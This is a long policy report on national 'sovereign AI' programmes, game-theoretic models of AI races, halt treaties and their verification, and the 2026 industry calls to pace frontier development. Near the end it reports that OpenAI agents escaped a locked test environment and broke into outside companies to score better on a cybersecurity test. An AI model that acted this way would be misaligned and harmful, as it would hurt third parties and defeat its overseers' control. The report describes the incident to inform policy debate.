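The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that the South Korean government cut two groups from the competition in January 2026. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but its model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen, and the government wanted every component trained in Korea. Naver replied that it could replace them with its own at any time. Nobody in China could have switched off the downloaded components, so the requirement did little to protect access and makes more sense as a test of Korean skill.

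The second round ended in August. According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), the best Korean model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of general ability. The leading American models scored 61 to 63, so meeting the target would have required a score above 57. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Korean organisations could download for free, had scored 51 in June, apparently on the same index.

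The 47-point model, Motif 3, came from Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff that had joined late. The government eliminated Motif despite that score. Benchmarks counted for only 40 per cent of the mark, and Motif came last with both the expert judges and the users, a group of 49 professionals and about 185 members of the public. Kan and colleagues found the decision baffling because Motif 3 was then the best open-weight model from outside China. They point out that the users knew which model they were testing and may have preferred famous companies. But benchmarks can also miss faults that users notice, and we can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

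Both Motif 3 and its larger competitor A.X K1 were cheap to train. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing power, including failed experiments. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, according to the CNAS index. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5 million to $8 million at the $2.95 an hour used earlier for an older chip. Almost any government could pay this much, but it would probably be harder to find 30 people able to do what Motif did.

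The government responded to the missed target by announcing a second programme in October, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, ten times the contest's budget. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the new goal is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, and private partners must match the public money. About 83 per cent of the public share is for 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the rest is for training data.

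The contest continues alongside the new programme. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government will choose the two finalists in February 2027, a month before the programme starts, and that it is unclear how the work will be divided between the contest and the programme.

The effect of a halt to AI development on South Korea's new programme would depend on the terms of the halt. If governments capped models at today's frontier, the country would have room to catch up, but if they banned large new training runs, it would own 10,000 chips that it could not use for their main purpose.

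### Quality and use of other national models

The UAE has come closer than any other country outside the United States and China to building a competitive model with heavy state support. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and its partners released K2 Think V2 in January 2026. The university called it a milestone for the country's "technological sovereignty" and described it as open from its training data onwards (MBZUAI, 2026). Artificial Analysis found that it performed about as well as leading open models from the United States and China, according to a news report on MEXC. The university paid for that evaluation.

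Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports that the UAE's Falcon H1 came first in a different kind of ranking, by Counterpoint Research. This ranking rewards government ownership, training from scratch, depth in the local language and wide deployment, so a model can score well even if it answers questions badly.

About 40 per cent of the model projects in the CNAS index now train from scratch, the highest share so far. CNAS finds that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. The Chinese Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 40 times as many, which reflects a much larger budget, although size doesn't measure quality.

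Weaker models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. India's Sarvam, which aims to support all 22 of the country's national languages, helps rural patients reach doctors through WhatsApp. SK Telecom has supplied A.X K1 for defence work. Companies' own models also do best at narrow or neglected jobs like these. But a list of deployments is weak evidence of benefit, because it doesn't show how many people use a model or what they would have used instead.

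### Exchanging one foreign supplier for another

Most countries that want to avoid American closed models build on someone else's open weights, most of which come from the United States or China. By August 2026, 14 of the 25 model projects that had disclosed a base model used Llama, including projects in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE used Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese developer 01.AI gave direct technical help with Kazakhstan's national model.

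A third source is the French company Mistral, whose models Bulgaria, Denmark and Poland have used. But Pablo Chavez, co-author of the CNAS index, notes in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, published in his newsletter Consensus Drift, that after Poland's project in February 2025, no new national project chose Mistral as a base that year. New European projects increasingly trained models from scratch. Chavez also warned that Meta and Alibaba might stop publishing their best weights. Meta has since released a new open model, Muse Spark Open, so the warning was premature in Meta's case, but every project built on Llama had to wait for one American company's decision.

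The UAE first used both American and Chinese technology. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to it because of its links with Chinese firms, and the country then reduced its use of Chinese technology to keep access to American chips. Joshi concludes that this deepened its reliance on Washington "in lieu of Beijing". The first version of K2 Think, released in September 2025, was nevertheless built on the Chinese model Qwen. For the second version, the university replaced Qwen with its own base model. Its researchers described the result, which they trained on Nvidia chips, as "top to bottom homemade", according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches 'sovereign' open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*.

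Relying on imported chips exposes a country to more foreign pressure than relying on downloaded model weights. Alibaba could not have disabled the UAE's copy of Qwen, but chips wear out and become outdated, and the US government can make their replacement conditional on how a country deals with China. American export controls on Nvidia chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A country that switches from American models to Chinese ones can therefore become more dependent on the United States if it buys more American hardware to run them.

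In April 2026 the US Commerce Department invited companies to form groups that would offer foreign buyers bundles of chips, cloud services and models with federal support, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Chinese firms sell similar bundles. Buying a bundle is convenient, but a country that relies on either the United States or China for all three has the most to lose if relations with that supplier break down.

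### China's drive to replace American technology

China can avoid this choice better than any other country because it has domestic suppliers at every layer. CSET lists chips from Huawei and Baidu, clouds from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. It also lists about 500 data-centre projects inside the country. CSET classes China's main motive as national interest, meaning security and economic strength.

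American AI services were the easiest for China to replace, because OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers, so Chinese developers don't have to compete with them for those customers. China already has the kind of domestic models that South Korea hopes its spending will produce.

Chips have been much harder for China. In May 2024 it set up its third state investment fund for semiconductors, with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in registered capital. This money was committed, not already spent, and covers the whole chip industry. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Such a rule guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while they improve, but it also makes Chinese developers work with weaker hardware.

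China's share of the world's computing power is much smaller than its share of the chips because its chips are less powerful on average. If the United States cut off all supplies tomorrow, China could continue to train models, but more slowly. South Korea and the UAE could keep using their existing chips but would have no comparable replacements.

American controls push China towards its own chips, as the ZTE case did, and every advance in those chips gives American officials another argument for tighter controls. China also builds data centres in Malaysia, Uzbekistan and South Africa, which gives those countries an alternative to American clouds.

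### Motives in official statements

Governments usually give several reasons for a project. Their statements are useful mainly because readers can check some of the reasons against what the governments bought.

Security is the main concern in government clouds. A consultant to Abu Dhabi's project says the aim is to ensure that sensitive data "does not leave the emirate". Local storage does that, at least in normal times, but it doesn't guarantee that the service will continue, because Oracle is subject to US government orders.

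Independence is the benefit governments most often claim for their AI programmes, and the hardest to reconcile with what they buy. A French presidential document, quoted in the CNAS index, presents three supercomputers, including one called Adastra, as strengthening the country's "strategic autonomy". But the part France added to Adastra in November 2024 consists of 112 AMD chips in a machine from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and both companies are American. In November 2025 Emmanuel Macron complained that the United States and China favour their own suppliers while Europe has a "non-European preference de facto", and he asked for European preference in public purchases. That could give firms such as Mistral steady customers, though it wouldn't quickly produce European AI chips.

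Economic motives differ with a country's position. The UAE wants an income that doesn't depend on oil, and India hopes that AI will raise living standards and reach people whom existing services neglect. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the American government expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to "set global AI standards", which other governments can read as a reason to have their own AI ecosystems.

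**Culture** is small countries' best argument for paying for a model, since foreign developers have little commercial reason to serve their languages. But a country can support its language and culture without a model of its own. Iceland gave OpenAI language data in return for help with preserving Icelandic, and Singapore's national strategy refers to pooling resources "among the like-minded". CSET regards cultural and regional influence as Singapore's main motive and notes that the country uses both American and Chinese technology.

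Governments seldom cite **prestige** as a motive in official documents, but their actions reveal it. South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. When Stanford HAI credited the country with five notable models in April 2026, the science ministry asked for another check. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*, the count rose to eight, including all five models from the national contest, and put South Korea third after the United States and China. The correction may have been justified, but it made no difference to the quality of the models. Prestige can be useful if it attracts researchers and investors, but it also encourages governments to train a model from scratch even where a fine-tuned one would serve their citizens better.

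### Local hosting sold as independence

Critics say that many governments pay for machines in their own countries and call the result sovereignty. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford HAI study of products that companies market as sovereign AI. The study reviewed public announcements from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and a less systematic selection from smaller firms. Nvidia had "AI factories" in 25 countries by June 2026, and OpenAI had 18 national partnerships. The study concludes that these products often change the form of a country's dependence instead of ending it.

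Cloud services can be sorted into three tiers. In the first, an American company runs the cloud and adds controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds. In the second, a local company runs the cloud on American technology. France's S3NS, for example, belongs mostly to the defence company Thales and uses Google's cloud software. The third tier consists of systems cut off from the supplier's global network, mainly for armies and intelligence agencies.

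These tiers protect against different threats. Customer-held keys can stop an American company from reading a ministry's files, but not from suspending the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend service in Europe, but litigation would be slow to help, and Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. A local operator could probably keep the second tier running until it needed updates or spare parts. A disconnected system should last longest, although Meinhardt and colleagues mention doubts that some European defence systems are fully disconnected.

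The study has a possible conflict of interest because Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers advises Google. These ties make the study's criticism of the companies' products more credible, but its advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers is in the companies' interest.

Smaller sellers also depend on foreign technology. Sovereign Australia AI plans to build an Australian model on Nvidia chips, and Meinhardt and colleagues found notable foreign dependencies in every company they reviewed. According to the FII Institute's *The Future of AI Is Built, Not Owned* (2026), Joséphine Kant, head of investment at the British government's Sovereign AI unit, called AI "the most globally interdependent object that humanity might have ever created".

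The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1999 that sovereignty was never a single thing. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* applies this to AI and recalls one of his examples, the Ottoman rulers who held full legal title to their territory while foreign creditors ran their customs revenue. A ministry is in a similar position if it has legal authority over a data centre that a foreign company can shut down.

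### What partial control is worth

Critics have shown that these programmes don't bring independence, but the programmes' defenders answer that independence was never a sensible standard. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) object to the view that a state is sovereign only if it can build the whole AI supply chain itself, because this standard leaves every country except the United States and perhaps China without an achievable goal. They want a state to have enough computing power of its own to make its dependence reversible. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, similarly treats sovereignty as a capacity to build up. Interoperability helps because a state can leave a supplier more easily if the state's systems also work with a competitor's.

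A fallback is the easiest benefit to defend, and the earlier decision rule supports having one for critical services. A government needs chips it owns, open-weight models and people who can run them, but not a frontier model. Many sovereign clouds do not provide this fallback because a foreign company operates them. India's public facility seems better suited, despite using only American chips, if Indian organisations run the machines and keep suitable models on them. States that want only a fallback also have little reason to oppose a halt to AI progress.

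States can gain bargaining power through AI, but it is expensive. Joshi credits the UAE with more influence over Washington, and more reliable access to the best models, because it hosts American supercomputers and invests in American firms. This influence comes much more from money and sites for data centres than from the UAE's own models, such as Falcon and K2 Think. Few countries have $148 billion to offer. The UAE also made concessions, accepting American conditions on its cooperation with China.

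Smaller countries may do better by working together. India obtained a supercomputer from the UAE under Indian data laws, and the UAE gained a foothold in a very large market. Companies are also working together. The Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, and in November 2026 the Korean finalist Upstage announced that it would develop sovereign AI products with Cohere, according to The Korea Herald's *Upstage teams up with Canada's Cohere for sovereign AI solutions* (2026). These partnerships share the cost of models but don't yet supply chips that could replace Nvidia's.

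Skills may be the longest-lasting benefit of these programmes, because engineers who have trained one model can evaluate foreign models, adapt them and train the next one. But those engineers can also leave the country. Motif lost its place in the contest even though it had built the best Korean model by the government's own benchmark, and Kan and colleagues expect that it may have to move abroad to find money and chips.

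## Models of AI races and of agreements to halt

A country that has trained its own model has something to lose from a halt. Whether it would agree to one depends partly on what it expects other countries to do, so researchers usually study the question with game theory.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each choose whether to halt or to race towards stronger AI. The table shows what a country gets from each combination.

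| | The other halts | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It halts | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

If the other country halts, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If the other country races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by halting. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2, although both would have gotten 3 if they had halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it.

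If the payoff from racing alone falls to 2.5, perhaps because other countries would impose sanctions, a country that expects the other to halt now does best to halt too, but it still does best to race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. If a country thinks the other will halt with probability t, it expects 3t + (1 − t) from halting and 2.5t + 2(1 − t) from racing. Halting is better if t is more than two-thirds.

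A chance of catastrophe can deter a country from racing, as the sanctions do. Under the original payoffs, if any race, by one country or both, has a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − p). This falls below 3 once p exceeds 25 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both racing | Halting alone | Confidence in the other's halt needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
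| 10 per cent | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | None is enough |
| 30 per cent | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 78 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 50 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 33 per cent |

Even when the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, a country that expects the other to race will race too, because a second racer adds no danger in this version of the model. If one racer meant a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and two meant 70 per cent, joining the race would be worth 0.6 and staying out 0.7, so each country would halt even if the other didn't.

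The threshold also depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a 10 per cent chance of doom is enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If they are equal in size, the chance must reach 50 per cent. One commenter objected that a winner might hope for a gain at least as large as the loss from doom. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also think trust is the main obstacle. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to bring decisive military power should also expect the race for it to be extremely dangerous.

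The wish to own AI affects these games mainly through the payoff from halting alone, since a country that stops while another continues may become the other's customer. Suppose that guaranteed access to the winner's AI raised this payoff from 1 to 1.8 in the stag hunt with 2.5 for racing alone. Each country would then halt if it were at least 29 per cent confident that the other would too, down from 67 per cent. In the original dilemma, the same guarantee would not change either country's choice, because racing alone would still bring 4.

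### What rivalry does to caution

Countries and companies also choose how carefully to race. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each of n teams has a level of capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If no team knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is

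1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if that is negative. The table uses µ = 1, so that capability and shortcuts matter about equally.

| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 per cent | 0 |
| 5 | 80 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 10 | 90 per cent | 80 per cent |

The danger therefore rises with the number of teams and with their fear of losing. Enmity here resembles the fear of dependence, because a state that could count on using the winner's AI would mind losing less.

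However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. If every team's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. National programmes far behind the frontier, as most of those described earlier are, then add almost nothing to the pressure on the leaders.

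Trailing teams may take more risks themselves, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were losing, and also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may behave differently from people playing a simplified game. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also made unsafe development faster and cheaper, but only developers who cut corners risked disaster, so it describes a company with a faulty product better than a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

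Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up frontier AI development. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario, so these figures illustrate the effect of competition and are not forecasts. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

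Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Open-weight releases fall well short of this, since they arrive months after the work and the weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model.

### Unequal rivals, trust and detection

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a moratorium on superintelligence between two countries that may be unequal. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control, and C is the cost of that loss, measured against the value of winning safely. Take the case in which the winner gets everything and the more capable country is fairly sure to win. For two equal countries, their formulas give these results:

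- If C is below 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both halt or both race, depending on trust.
- If C is above 8.9, each halts whatever the other does.

Now suppose one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader will halt if the laggard does, however low C is, but the laggard will match a halt only if C is above 3.7. If C is 3, two equally matched countries could agree to halt, but in the unequal pair the leader would halt and the laggard would race.

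Countries that are catching up therefore seem to be the main obstacle to a halt, though the formulas show only which choice is better, not by how much. Under the same equations, a laggard with a 1 per cent chance of winning gains less than 1 per cent of the value of victory by racing against a halted leader. A modest offer of access or trade could outweigh that gain. China might reject such an offer because it has a real chance of winning, but most countries with sovereign AI programmes have no such chance.

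The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect more players would make a moratorium harder. A country that "pauses" in the model can still win later, so the model describes a slowdown better than a permanent ban. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one of two equal countries will develop human-level AI. In the model, countries speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when it doesn't. Because the model assumes that one country will succeed, it can't represent a lasting halt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, adds risks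 that accumulate over time and finds that they could support cooperation against the spread of the technology.

Companies might restrain themselves without a treaty if the danger were high enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can keep pacing themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research can keep up, but permanent racing can't last. In between, either can happen. If racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety research can keep up with half that speed, pacing together is better for both firms once racing carries a risk of catastrophe above about 10 per cent a year. Each firm might still be tempted to race alone, especially if it can hide its progress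 and build a lead before its rival responds.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, models trust when each firm suspects that its rival may never be willing to stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, even if both are willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting until the other has stopped.

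Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals usually increases the danger, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden progress increases it. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts the leader to take shortcuts. In the newer model, firms can respond to each other, which gives them a reason to keep their word while others are watching. A treaty with regular inspections is more like the newer model.

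### Treaty designs

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and required approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI. Governments would track down the world's AI chips, and anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

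These limits are far below the frontier. At the speed and price used earlier to estimate the cost of Kimi K2.5, a run of 10²⁴ calculations takes about 700,000 H100-hours and costs roughly $2 million. South Korea's A.X K1 probably needed about three times as many calculations, so the treaty would have banned it. A week of fine-tuning on one eight-chip server would stay below both limits if only the new training counted. Self-hosting would remain legal, but one copy of Kimi K3 needs 24 H100s, so its owner would have to accept monitoring. That would be awkward for a defence ministry that hosts its own model to keep secrets, since inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

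The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods would otherwise make the limits on computing power less effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check what researchers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on more measurable tasks, such as finding chips and checking that their owners aren't using them for a large training run.

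If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* says that states could resort to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" if nothing else worked. A state that fears foreign control over its AI might well see such enforcement as another form of that control.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a pause could last. Two countries have payoffs in the same order as in the first game above: 3.2 for racing secretly while the other halts, 2.5 for a joint pause, 1 for a joint race and 0.6 for halting alone. If inspections uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which it can still respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

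m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1)) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up by cheating (w = 12), so the monthly detection rate m has to be about 0.032 to give a one-in-three chance of catching it in time. Each country's gain from the pause justifies paying for a rate of at most 0.056, so the agreement works only while w is at least 6.9 months. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, which brings w below 6.9 months after about 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement would never start.

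The payoffs and inspection costs behind these dates are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. A pause that lets countries keep buying chips becomes harder to police every month, even if nobody trains a model.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how countries would leave or relax an agreement, assuming that NATO members and China have signed. The proposal sets a fixed term, after which a new organisation would decide when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke had in mind a case where an outsider acquires enough chips to match the signatories, and chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

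### How ownership works against a halt

The number of countries and companies that must agree to a halt depends on its limit. Few organisations could afford to break a limit close to today's frontier, but many companies and almost any government could afford to break MIRI's, which is roughly $2 million. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a count of 72 projects to build human-level AI in 37 countries in 2020, and warns that the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. If each capable country independently had a 5 per cent chance of breaking the halt in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10 per cent with two countries and 40 per cent with ten.

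Not every country would have a veto, however. Scher and colleagues think that a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, but they expect the two could get nearly everyone else to join. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, which most national programmes need.

Ownership also gives people a stake in continued development. If a halt stopped work on a national model, a ministry that had bought chips for it, as South Korea plans to, would have to justify the wasted money. In the stag hunt above, a player gets 3 from a joint halt and 2.5 from racing alone. If halting also meant writing off an investment worth 0.6, the joint halt would bring only 2.4, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for lifting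 a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. Investors and officials would probably also lobby against the limit before anyone signed it.

A halt is harder to check when more places have chips and skilled people. A cluster of 10,000 chips as fast as H100s would pass MIRI's limit in three days, and 80 would pass it in a year, so inspectors would have to watch installations that an ordinary large company might own. Sixteen such chips would need five years, which helps explain why the treaty exempts small owners. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research they want to restrict. National programmes train more of them, and Motif needed fewer than 30 staff to build South Korea's best model.

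*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware and keep the chip supply chain concentrated, so that they can still restrain AI later if they need to. Sovereign AI programmes often aim for the opposite. If Japan and China succeed in making their own advanced chips, they will be less exposed to American pressure, and a future halt will require monitoring more factories.

### Why owners might accept a halt

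Most private AI has little to do with the race, because running or tuning an existing model doesn't advance the frontier. Even the strict treaty MIRI proposes would let hospitals and banks keep doing this. They might benefit from a halt, because their models and chips would go out of date more slowly. Few organisations go on to train large models. Cursor did so because it was competing with its own suppliers, but most organisations aren't in that position.

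States that can't keep up may also gain from a halt. With a constant budget they fall further behind every year, as estimated earlier, and a halt would stop this at no extra cost to them. At worst, a low limit like MIRI's would freeze the current ranking, which sounds unfair to those at the bottom, though without a halt they would realistically fall even further behind.

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* gives middle powers (states with some influence but no realistic chance of leading in AI) an even stronger reason. It assumes that AI will eventually automate AI research, so the leader's advantage will keep growing. A race between superpowers then ends in one of three ways: the winner dominates everyone, people lose control of the AI, or a country losing the race starts a war. Middle powers do badly in all three. Their remaining option, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager",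 is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and respects their independence.

If those assumptions are right, middle powers should be among the strongest supporters of a halt. They also have some leverage to press for one, since the Netherlands and Taiwan host companies that every frontier developer depends on. But the argument is much weaker if AI doesn't automate AI research, and the essay acknowledges that a plateau in AI progress would make the future harder to predict. A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology would mostly see a halt as a delay to productivity gains.

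### Guaranteed access and the nuclear precedent

States may not need to own AI if they can rely on someone else's. Nuclear weapons are the best-known precedent. West Germany and Japan accepted American protection and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 instead of building their own bombs. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops, and gave it up under American pressure. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but even today only nine have them.

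The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised its members access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up weapons and accepting inspections. An AI treaty could similarly offer states reliable use of existing models in return for giving up frontier training. According to Finke, countries accepted such intrusive inspections because they feared nuclear war. Governments would probably need a comparable fear of AI to accept inspectors in their data centres.

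France built its own bomb even though its alliance with the United States included a security guarantee, because Charles de Gaulle doubted that Americans would risk their own cities for Paris. Britain helped develop the first atomic bomb, but Congress ended nearly all cooperation in 1946. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

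An AI guarantee would be harder to believe than a nuclear one. American nuclear protection defends allies against third countries, but an ally that rents American AI needs protection from the United States itself, as the order of June 2026 showed. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, expects that other countries will be reluctant to give up Chinese models now that they know American ones can become unavailable overnight. MacCarthy recommends common safety tests for all models, including open Chinese ones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China back a single laboratory. That could end the race between them, but it would leave everyone else with one supplier unless the laboratory had a duty to serve them.

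Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a strategy in which a state commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The state would have few alternatives if the superpower broke its promise. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against developing frontier AI themselves, but wants them to keep other leverage, such as factories and chip production. It mentions putting American data centres where they would be easy to attack, so that the United States would have something to lose.

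A less alarming way to make a guarantee credible would be to keep a copy of the model in the ally's own data centre, under the ally's control. During a race, a developer would be unlikely to agree to this, because the copy could leak to competitors and would need replacing every few months. Under a halt, the copy would stay current, and a leak would matter less because the developer would no longer be protecting a lead it hoped to extend. Access guarantees and a halt could therefore support each other, but someone would have to offer the guarantee before the halt began. Britain regained American cooperation only after it had built its own nuclear weapons, and a government that follows that example will want to train its own model before it negotiates.

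## How states and firms answered the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Formal models suggest that countries with a real chance of catching up will resist a halt, and that countries with no such chance should welcome it. In the second half of 2026, the companies that build the strongest AI models asked governments to help slow AI development, and others had to take sides publicly. Because the companies' leaders proposed a slowdown rather than a halt, the replies are only indirect evidence of how anyone would react to a halt.

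### From an open letter to a draft law

The immediate background was an accident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. Its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, who had been a leading advocate of fast development, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its training because of it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

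A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

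Dario Amodei thought that point had come, for two reasons. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the whole internet.

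Amodei proposed three steps to pace AI development. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could make a large difference. But pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he thought it could preserve the American lead.

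*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. As Parekh summarises them, companies at or near the frontier would have to:

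- assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally;
- let the government or licensed testers examine their models and, if necessary, block training as well as release;
- host outside evaluators;
- wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- stop at set levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

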